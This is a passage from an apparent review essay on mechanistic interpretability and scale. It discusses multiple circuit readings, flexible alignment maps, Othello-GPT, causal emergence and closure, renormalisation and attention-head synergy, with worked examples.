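In further experiments, they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, presumably because each neuron had less freedom. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the full network has at least that many if it has any.

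The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many readings fit, and the group counts the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Two circuits may also both be real. In Singh's networks, several induction heads could do the same job, and a complete description would list them all. Contradictory readings of a single neuron are harder to explain, because redundancy can't make it both an "or" and an "and".

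### When the mapping supplies the algorithm

An explanation can also pass because the alignment map is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
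- Every input leaves a different pattern of activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if each pattern of activations identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover the inputs, compute the answer the algorithm would give, and produce activations that lead to that answer. This is possible even if the network uses a completely different method.

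The experiments went further than the proof, because the maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models and the indirect-object task. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the person acting in the second part of the sentence was named first or second. With a nonlinear map, they got perfect agreement even in models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement from the beginning. A linear map gave good agreement only once the model did well on the task.

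The maps generalised to new sentences, so they hadn't simply memorised the training examples. But they failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared during the maps' training. An algorithm for finding the indirect object should work for any name, so testing a map on new names seems a useful check.

### Simpler maps and more tests

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which are too simple to carry out an algorithm themselves. This assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do not always do so. Linear maps can be misleading even when the assumption holds. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) constructed a nonsensical rule for English, "use a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman", and found a linear map that made Pythia-1b appear to follow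 it.

The trick needs two unrelated directions. Suppose that one separates sentences by the subject's gender, with a value of −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and that the model never uses it to choose a verb. The other controls the verb, which is singular for negative values and plural for positive ones. Both "The man" and "The woman" have a value of −1 on it. Now rotate the axes by 45°, so that one new coordinate is the sum of the two values divided by $\sqrt2$, and copy only that coordinate from "The woman" to "The man":

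| | Gender | Verb number |
|---|---|---|
| The man | −3 | −1 |
| The woman | +3 | −1 |
| The man, after the exchange | 0 | +2 |

The model now gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one, as the nonsensical rule predicts. Gender seems to cause the change, although the exchange created the connection between gender and the verb's number. With a rotation, this works only if there is a wide gap between the genders, but a linear map that can also stretch the axes doesn't need that gap.

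A flexible map can also supply the connection between a plausible hypothesis and a network. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, but no rotation had located a carry variable in it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one after allowing the map to stretch two dimensions. Removing those dimensions reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition. Other components might have compensated, but a similar map could also link the carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than ten, which makes it more likely that the map supplied the connection.

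Further tests can expose some of these errors. One can check where ordinary inputs lie, as well as removing the proposed variable. For real agreement between subject and verb, plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs, but for the false rule, all the sentences began in the singular region. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a test for individual inputs, which connects two inputs only if an exchange works in both directions and then finds groups in which nearly all pairs are connected. An algorithm that scores 80% overall may be right about one kind of input and wrong about another, and this method shows which inputs to examine. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes a mathematical approach and works out which changes of representation are guaranteed to keep an abstraction valid, though one must already have a valid abstraction to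 use this result.

One can also accept several explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour and help to control it, a position Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. It is harder to defend when the explanations lead to different predictions about untested cases.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

It may be easier to find out whether two networks work in the same way than to explain how they work. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) made variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. They then checked whether each variant's activations were closer to those of the network it came from or the other network, after allowing for linear transformations. The score is 1 if the variants are no closer to the networks they came from, and 0 if they are always closer.

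The pair tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. Two networks with the same solution scored high when compared. The average score was 0.43 for networks that used different sorting methods and 0.01 for a sorting network compared with a counting one. The score thus reflected broad similarities between algorithms as well as exact matches.

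On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 across the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in training text and architecture, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. The permutation experiment is better evidence because its algorithms were known. Making the variants also requires a list of components that don't matter, and Méloux's results show that there may be several such lists.

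### Othello-GPT: a board or a collection of rules

Othello-GPT is a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next move, without any input showing the board. According to Leask and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2022) found that networks of this kind explicitly represent the state of the board. On this account, the network tracks whether each of the 64 squares is empty and, if not, whose disc is on it, and uses this to find legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead describes the network as a large collection of separate rules, each about a small part of the board. Such a rule might be: "If a player has just moved to C4, the opponent has D4 and the player already has E4, then D4 changes hands."

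The best evidence for the board description comes from interventions. When Li's group edited the activations to change the disc on a square, the predicted moves changed to match the new position. The board description is also much more compact, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is. At a finer scale, the activity of many neurons fits a local pattern of moves and discs, which is evidence for separate rules. One general procedure for turning discs over would not need a different rule for each part of the board.

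Both descriptions may be correct, since the network could use the rules to work out the board. They lead to different expectations about unusual positions, because a general procedure should work equally well everywhere, while a collection of rules should fail where the network never learned the rule it needs. If the rules predict a wrong board in some position, and the network then makes the illegal moves that would be legal on that board, a full account needs both descriptions.

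One could test how complete the board description is by taking two games that reach the same position by different routes, with the same player to move, and swapping their activations at the last move. If later layers use only the board, the predictions should stay the same. If the predictions change, the network also uses information about the route, and the board is only an approximate summary.

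### Marr's levels and the case for using several

Neuroscientists have long faced a similar choice. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed for any system that processes information. They illustrate them with a cash register:

| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
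| Computational | What does the system compute? | Sums of prices |
| Algorithmic | What representation and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added from the right, with carries |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits |

These levels are different from granularity. Two dictionaries of different sizes both belong to the algorithmic level, because both describe representations. Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between levels. He et al. count a set of neurons that encodes grammatical number as part of the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, which are already known, and say that all the open questions are at the other two levels.

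The argument for using several levels is that each one narrows down the others. Knowing the task rules out many algorithms, and knowing the components rules out algorithms they could not carry out. In Nanda's work on modular addition, the task alone would not have suggested that the network used sines and cosines, and without knowing the task it would have been hard to see what they were for. Detail alone can be of little use. Biologists mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still could not explain its behaviour from the map. Marr used the comparison of bird flight, which he thought one should study by starting with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

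Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic than Méloux's group about finding a single explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the network's outputs and its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, and they argue that each network has one ideal explanation of this kind. Even if they are right, current tests may be unable to identify it. Their standard would rule out algorithms that match only the outputs, but it still requires a way to translate activations into steps, and the alternative readings of XOR arise in that translation.

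### Starting from the whole representation

Other researchers start with the activations of an entire layer and look for directions that represent concepts such as honesty. This is what He and colleagues call a top-down approach, in contrast to the bottom-up study of circuits, and they trace it to a view in neuroscience that focuses on the activity of whole populations of neurons. Its practical advantage is that researchers can often control a behaviour without knowing which components produce it. For example, Mohapatra and Bassett's task edit worked when applied to all the activations entering one layer, whereas resetting a single head had little effect. A researcher who had started with the heads might have missed what the layer as a whole was doing.

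However, control is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that parasite features can also arise here, if a direction that identifies one concept happens to steer an unrelated output. To learn whether the network normally uses a direction, researchers still have to find which components write to it and which read from it.

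## Mathematical criteria for choosing a scale

Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing a dictionary's size in advance. Theorists of complex systems have proposed general rules for choosing a scale of description, meant to apply to gases and brains as well as neural networks. Some look for the scale at which causes most tightly determine effects, and others look for scales at which they can predict a system's behaviour without knowing its finer details. Physicists have a third method, renormalisation, in which they remove detail step by step and track what remains.

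A system with four states, A, B, C and D, is enough to compare the first two ideas. From A, B or C, the system moves to A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. Once in D, it stays there. The obvious simplification is to merge A, B and C into a single state M, so that M always leads to M and D always leads to D.

### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel and his co-authors proposed measuring how strongly a system's present state determines its next one, as Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, recounts. An experimenter sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and records what comes next. The effective information is the mutual information between the state set and the state that follows:

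$$\text{EI} = H(E) - \frac1n\sum_{c} H(E\mid c)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, $E$ is the next state and $c$ is the state the experimenter set. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who doesn't know which state was set, and the second is the average uncertainty for someone who does. A system shows causal emergence, in the 2013 sense, if merging states raises this number.

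In the four-state system, setting each state equally often makes all four next states equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. The uncertainty about the next state is 1.58 bits if the system starts in A, B or C and zero if it starts in D, so the second term averages 1.19 bits. Subtracting the second term from the first gives an effective information of 0.81 bits. The merged system has two equally likely outcomes and no uncertainty once the starting state is known, so its effective information is 1 bit. Merging A with D instead, and averaging their transitions, gives only 0.07 bits, so the measure distinguishes a sensible simplification from a bad one.

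The sensible merging gains effective information only because the experiment changes. Setting each of the four states equally often puts the system somewhere in M three quarters of the time, while setting the two merged states equally often puts it there half of the time. If A, B and C are instead set with probability 1/6 each and D with probability 1/2, to match the merged experiment, the two terms become 1.79 and 0.79, and the detailed system also has 1 bit of effective information. Similarly, setting M three quarters of the time lowers the merged system's effective information to 0.81 bits. Any gain from merging must come from such a change, because merging states can never increase mutual information when the probabilities at the two scales match.

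Hoel defends giving states equal weights at each scale. If the weights of merged states had to come from the details, he argues, nobody could assess the link between a light switch and a bulb without counting the atoms in each. Equal weights reasonably describe how people experiment, since someone who flips a switch chooses between on and off. But this doesn't show that the 0.19 extra bits are extra causal power.

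Hoel's revised theory replaces effective information with a pair of quantities that he calls causal primitives. Determinism is high if each cause has a predictable effect, and degeneracy is high if many causes share the same effects. Their difference is the old measure divided by its maximum:

$$\text{CP} = \text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy} = \frac{\text{EI}}{\log_2 n}$$

The revised theory also doesn't pick a single winner. Hoel follows a path from the detailed description to a coarse one and credits each step with the increase in CP that it brings. For the four-state system, one such path merges A and B first and then adds C:

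| States | Effective information | CP | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| AB, C, D | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| ABC, D | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

He calls a system more complex when the gains after the first row are spread more evenly over the path. Of two otherwise similar systems with eight states, the one with only large-scale structure had a spread of 1.67 bits, and the one that also had structure at intermediate scales had a spread of 2.07 bits.

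With matched weights, CP still rises from 0.5 to 1, so the revised theory escapes the objection in its original form. Hoel adds that CP can rise even when both scales use the probabilities with which the system actually visits its states. The rise is less impressive, however, because both descriptions transmit 1 bit and only the maximum changes, from 2 bits for four states to 1 bit for two. Hoel also has a version without logarithms, based on how probable an effect is with and without its cause. In that version, the matched system's score rises from 0.6 to 1, mostly because the merged description has fewer outcomes to tell apart, and it is easier to predict "A, B or C" than to predict which of the three will occur.

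One of Hoel's own examples supports this reading. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its block. Merging each block into a single state leaves effective information at 1 bit but raises CP from 1/3 to 1. Hoel presents this as a case of emergence that effective information did not detect. But the blocks are the same size, so equal weights on the eight states already put half the weight on each block. With no mismatch in the weights, effective information does not increase, as the objection implies.

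The path in the table is also arbitrary, since nothing about A and B sets them apart from C. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) avoids choosing a path by examining every possible grouping, of which there are 15 for four states and 4,140 for eight. It credits each grouping only with its gain over the best finer grouping beneath it. In the four-state system, AB, AC and BC would each get 0.17. This treats the three pairs alike but still credits them, though they correspond to nothing in particular. The earlier objection still applies because the method keeps the equal weights and the division by $\log_2 n$.

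The examples in both papers are small Markov chains (systems whose next state depends only on the present one) with known transition probabilities. A trained network would raise two further difficulties. Setting its activations to every possible pattern equally often would produce almost only patterns that never occur in use. Each layer's output also follows exactly from its input, so determinism is already at its maximum and merging could raise CP only by reducing degeneracy.

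### Causal closure

A programmer who writes c = a + b doesn't need to know what the transistors are doing. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, take this independence as the mark of a real higher level. Let $X$ be the detailed state of a system and $Z = f(X)$ a summary of it. The summary is closed if, for someone who knows its history, the detailed history adds nothing to predictions of its future:

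$$I\big(X_{\le t}\,;\,Z_{>t}\,\big|\,Z_{\le t}\big) = 0$$

In the four-state system, let $Z$ record only whether the system is in M or D. Neither ever changes into the other, so no uncertainty remains that knowing the details could remove, and the quantity is zero. Unlike the gain in effective information, this result doesn't depend on how often anyone sets each state.

A summary can be closed without being fully predictable. Suppose that A, B and C, which the summary groups into M, each have a 10% chance of moving to D at every step, and that D has a 10% chance of moving back to one of them at random. Whether the system will next be in M or D is uncertain, but knowing which of the three states it is in doesn't improve the prediction, so the summary is still closed. If only A can move to D, the summary is no longer closed. The chance of moving to D is then 3.3% given only that the system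 is in M, but 10% given that it is in A. Knowing the exact state gives about 0.05 bits of information per step about whether the system will move to D.

For a Markov chain, a grouping of states meets the criterion if it is strongly lumpable, meaning that all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. Rosas and colleagues give the example of gas molecules in two connected chambers, where at each step one randomly chosen molecule may change sides. Forty molecules have about a trillion possible arrangements, but the number of molecules on the left has only 41 possible values. The chance that this number goes up or down depends only on its current value. The count can therefore be simulated exactly without tracking individual molecules.

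Too many summaries are closed for closure alone to settle the choice. A summary that puts all four states into one group is trivially closed because it never changes. A summary that keeps only random noise is also closed, because the past doesn't help predict it. In the original four-state system, 6 of the 15 groupings are strongly lumpable, including the most detailed one and the one that merges all the states.

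Rosas and colleagues reply by comparing what the levels compute. They put two histories in the same class, called a causal state, if both lead to the same predictions. The causal states and the transitions between them form the simplest machine that can generate the observed behaviour. This machine has only one state for a summary that produces a constant or pure noise, so they count such a summary as trivial. In the four-state system, A, B and C all lead to the same predictions, so the full description has only two causal states, as does every closed grouping that keeps D separate. The six groupings thus reduce to two machines, one with two states and a trivial one with one state. By this standard, merging just A and B leaves the computation unchanged, although the merge received a credit of 0.17 above.

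The group proves that predictive closure is equivalent to causal closure, in which the summary captures every difference that matters for its own future. The causal reading holds only if $X$ records everything relevant; otherwise the result is only about prediction. Hoel objects that closure shows that a description is valid but not what it adds to the system's causal workings. This is correct, but it may be an advantage, because a summary can pass the test without being assumed to have any causal power of its own.

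Rosas and colleagues do work through one neural network, the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory. Its $n$ neurons are each on (+1) or off (−1), and the connection between two neurons is stronger the more often they match in the stored patterns. The summary consists of one number per pattern, the overlap between that pattern $p^\mu$ and the current activity:

$$Z^\mu = \frac1n\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i$$

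The input to neuron $j$ is then $\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$, which depends on the neurons' activities only through the overlaps $Z^\mu$. Suppose there are four neurons and the patterns are (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −). The activities (+, +, +, −) and (+, +, −, +) both have an overlap of 0.5 with each pattern. In both cases the first two neurons receive an input of 1 and the last two an input of 0, so the next step has the same probabilities. We can therefore predict which memory the network will retrieve without knowing which of the last two neurons was on.

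This follows from the formula for the connections. A transformer's weights come from training, which provides no such guarantee. Rosas and colleagues also warn that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the machines become too big to estimate. Researchers can still test a proposed summary for closure without building the whole machine. For instance, swapping activations between two Othello games would test whether the board is a closed summary. The predictions probably won't match exactly, so researchers would also have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

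### Renormalisation

Renormalisation deals with tolerated differences directly, by following what happens to each quantity as detail is removed. A chain of magnets known as the one-dimensional Ising model shows how. Each magnet, or spin, points up ($s_i = +1$) or down ($s_i = -1$), and neighbours tend to agree. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

$$e^{K(s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+\cdots)}$$

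where the coupling $K$ sets how strong this tendency is. One step of renormalisation goes as follows:

1. Coarse-grain by removing every second spin. For $s_2$, this means adding up the probabilities for its two possible values:

$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big)$$

The result is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they don't.

2. Find the coupling $K'$ that would have the same effect if $s_1$ and $s_3$ were direct neighbours. The ratio of the two cases must be $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$, which is the same as

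$$\tanh K' = (\tanh K)^2$$

3. Rescale by halving all distances, so that $s_1$ and $s_3$ really are neighbours. The chain now has its original form with a new coupling, and the next step can begin.

Starting from $K = 1$, the coupling falls to 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, but no information about the remaining spins is lost. The correlation between neighbours in this model is $\tanh K$, which is 0.76 at the start and 0.58 after one step. The second value is exactly the correlation between spins two places apart in the original chain.

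The coupling stops changing only at zero, where the spins are independent, and at infinity, where they all agree. Near zero, a small coupling shrinks with every step, so physicists call it irrelevant. Near infinity, the small shortfall from perfect agreement grows with every step, so they call it relevant. If neighbours start with a correlation of 0.999, it falls to 0.998 after one step, 0.996 after two, and 0.36 after ten, when neighbours represent spins 1,024 places apart in the original chain. The chain looks ordered over a few dozen spins and random over many thousands, so the right description depends on which distance is of interest.

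Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to build methods of this kind for neural networks. They distinguish two cutoffs on detail. The implicit cutoff comes from the network, which has limited data, parameters and training and so resolves the structure of its data only down to some level of detail. Directions in which its activations hardly vary may indicate that level. The explicit cutoff comes from the researcher's tool, such as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or the number of clusters used to group neurons. They argue that the explicit cutoff should respect the implicit one. A dictionary that splits features more finely than the network does would describe the tool rather than the network.

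What they hope to gain is a guarantee about the discarded detail. For activations $h$, an output of interest $y$ and a set $V$ of discarded directions, it could look like this:

$$|y(h+\delta)-y(h)| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every } \delta \in V \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le r$$

No change of size $r$ or less within the discarded directions could then move the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on ordinary text. Suppose that activations along one direction normally vary by 0.01 and that the output changes by 50 times as much. Ignoring the direction typically causes an error of 0.5, which may be tolerable, but an input that pushed the activations by 1 along that direction would change the output by 50. Greenspan and colleagues are concerned with such cases, where rare and dangerous behaviour depends on details that look like noise.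 A related problem occurs in physics when a "dangerously irrelevant" quantity shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects the large-scale result.

The main obstacle is that networks have no agreed notion of distance. In the Ising chain, it is clear which spins are neighbours and what halving the distance between them means. The neurons in a layer have no such order, because rearranging them along with their weights leaves every output unchanged. Greenspan and colleagues list several substitutes, including the distance between tokens in a text, the depth of a layer, and the size of the main patterns of variation in a kernel, a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. These measures can disagree, for example when a direction that marks text in a rare language stays constant for thousands of tokens but accounts for little of the variation over a whole corpus. Such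 a direction would be coarse by distance in the text but fine by variance. Rescaling also has no obvious counterpart, since a network's activations have no physical units to adjust.

Even in physics, the procedure is rarely as tidy as it is in one dimension. Removing spins in the same way from a two-dimensional grid creates long-distance couplings between the remaining spins, and cutting these off by hand makes the result inexact. Greenspan and colleagues expect a badly chosen scale in a network to produce similarly tangled descriptions.

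For neural networks, most of this is still a research programme. Mathematical results exist for networks in the limit of infinite width, where kernels fully determine the behaviour. The clearest practical parallel is in diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise in stages. The amount of noise provides a scale from coarse outlines to fine texture. The group considers this parallel incomplete and doesn't claim that neural networks are strictly renormalisable. It calls for a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool to extract such features from real networks, but leaves both to future work. It also says that guarantees proved for idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

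### Synergy between attention heads

Synergy is the one measure of this family with substantial results from ordinary language models. It bears on the choice of scale because a list of single heads leaves out any information that two heads carry only in combination. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for such pairs in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families:

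1. Give the model prompts from six categories of cognitive task and let it write 100 tokens in reply to each.
2. At every token, record the length of each head's output vector, which gives one series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.
3. For every pair of heads, estimate how much of the information that the two series carry about their own future is redundant and how much is synergistic.
4. Average over all the pairs that include a given head, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

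Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. Experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. Experts are blocks of neurons, and the model uses only a few of these blocks for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was missing at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

When the group then removed heads in order of synergy, the models' output changed more than when it removed them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Finally, the group trained only half of the heads of a small Qwen model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations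 over five runs of each. With supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These experiments show that the heads with high scores matter, but synergy may not be the reason. The scores are highest in the middle layers, and the experiments compared these heads with random ones from the whole model. Any other property that makes middle layers important would give the same result. A fairer control would compare synergistic and redundant heads in the same layer. The analysis also reduces each head's output to the length of a vector, which discards most of the information in it. A head that copies "Mary" and later copies "John" with equal strength gets the same number both times. The analysis covers only pairs of heads, so it can miss information that takes three heads to convey.

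The estimate of synergy depends on a convention for measuring redundancy. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study used a common rule that sets the redundancy of two sources to the smaller of the amounts of information that each provides alone. If two heads don't interact, and each series gives 0.2 bits about its own next value and nothing about the other's, together they give 0.4 bits about the pair of next values. The rule sets redundancy at 0.2 bits, which leaves nothing unique to either head, so the remaining 0.2 bits count as synergy despite the lack of interaction. This is the simplest version of the calculation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues use an extended version that also divides up the information about the future, and it needs the same kind of rule. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the rule suits some kinds of data better than others and may overstate redundancy. In this decomposition,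 overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

Riedl and Rosas treat the study as a leading example of what their approach can do, but Rosas co-wrote it, so their account is not independent support. Others use the word "synergy" more loosely. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) sorts the attention heads of models that handle both images and text, and labels as "synergy heads" all those whose total information isn't negligible, so a head can get the label without combining anything.

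The evidence from real language models is thus thin. It identifies heads that deserve attention but doesn't yet show at which scale to describe them. Riedl and Rosas point to one step toward finding that scale. Researchers can train a network to find the summary $V$ that maximizes $S$, the group score Riedl used for his agents, instead of choosing $V$ first and then computing $S$.

### A fact about the network or about the question

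A square peg just under an inch wide fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the geometry explains this and that a full account of the molecules would not, or at least not as well. In *The Explanatory Value of Selecting the Appropriate Scale(s)*, Jansson sorts the possible reasons why the geometry might explain it better into three kinds.

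On the first view, explanations exist in the world regardless of who asks for them. If the larger scale explains something new, there must be causes at that scale which the smaller one lacks. Hoel's theory is an attempt to measure those causes. The view is appealing because some groupings are better than others for nearly every purpose. No change in anybody's interests would make A and D behave alike. But the view faces an old philosophical problem, which is that the parts already seem to cause everything that happens. The calculations above sharpen this problem because the supposed extra power of M came either from different weights or from having fewer states to predict, and the person doing the calculation chooses both.

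The opposite view is that the right scale depends on what the questioner wants to know. Elliott Sober replied to Putnam that the molecular details may interest others even if they don't interest Putnam, and that an explanation with more detail than someone wanted is still an explanation. In the four-state system, the merged description is enough to determine whether the system will ever reach D, but finding out how often it visits A requires the detailed one.

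Jansson describes a position in between, with James Woodward's theory as its main example. On this theory, an explanation shows what would have happened if things had been different. Our interests determine which question we ask, but not what the answer depends on. Jansson illustrates this with a bead sliding down a frictionless wire bent into a regular spiral. Viewed from far enough away, the wire has a constant radius. Describing it at this larger scale adds no new forces, but makes it easier to see that the bead's motion depends only on its height. This is just as true, but hard to notice, when one calculates the forces at each point.

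This middle position fits the mathematics best. The system determines whether a summary is closed and whether a given change to the activations can move a given output by more than $\varepsilon$. But someone has to choose the summary, the output and the tolerance, so Greenspan and colleagues define relevance only relative to the quantities one wants to preserve.

Jansson credits Laura Franklin-Hall with identifying a weakness in this compromise. Many sets of variables can answer the same question correctly, including long, contrived lists. Woodward's theory may not be able to rule out these lists without appealing either to our interests or to "natural" divisions in the world. To strengthen their case with a trained network, defenders of natural divisions would have to show that criteria with different assumptions, applied with different weights and for different outputs, keep selecting the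 same parts. Even in the four-state system, the criteria give different answers about whether merging A and B achieves anything.
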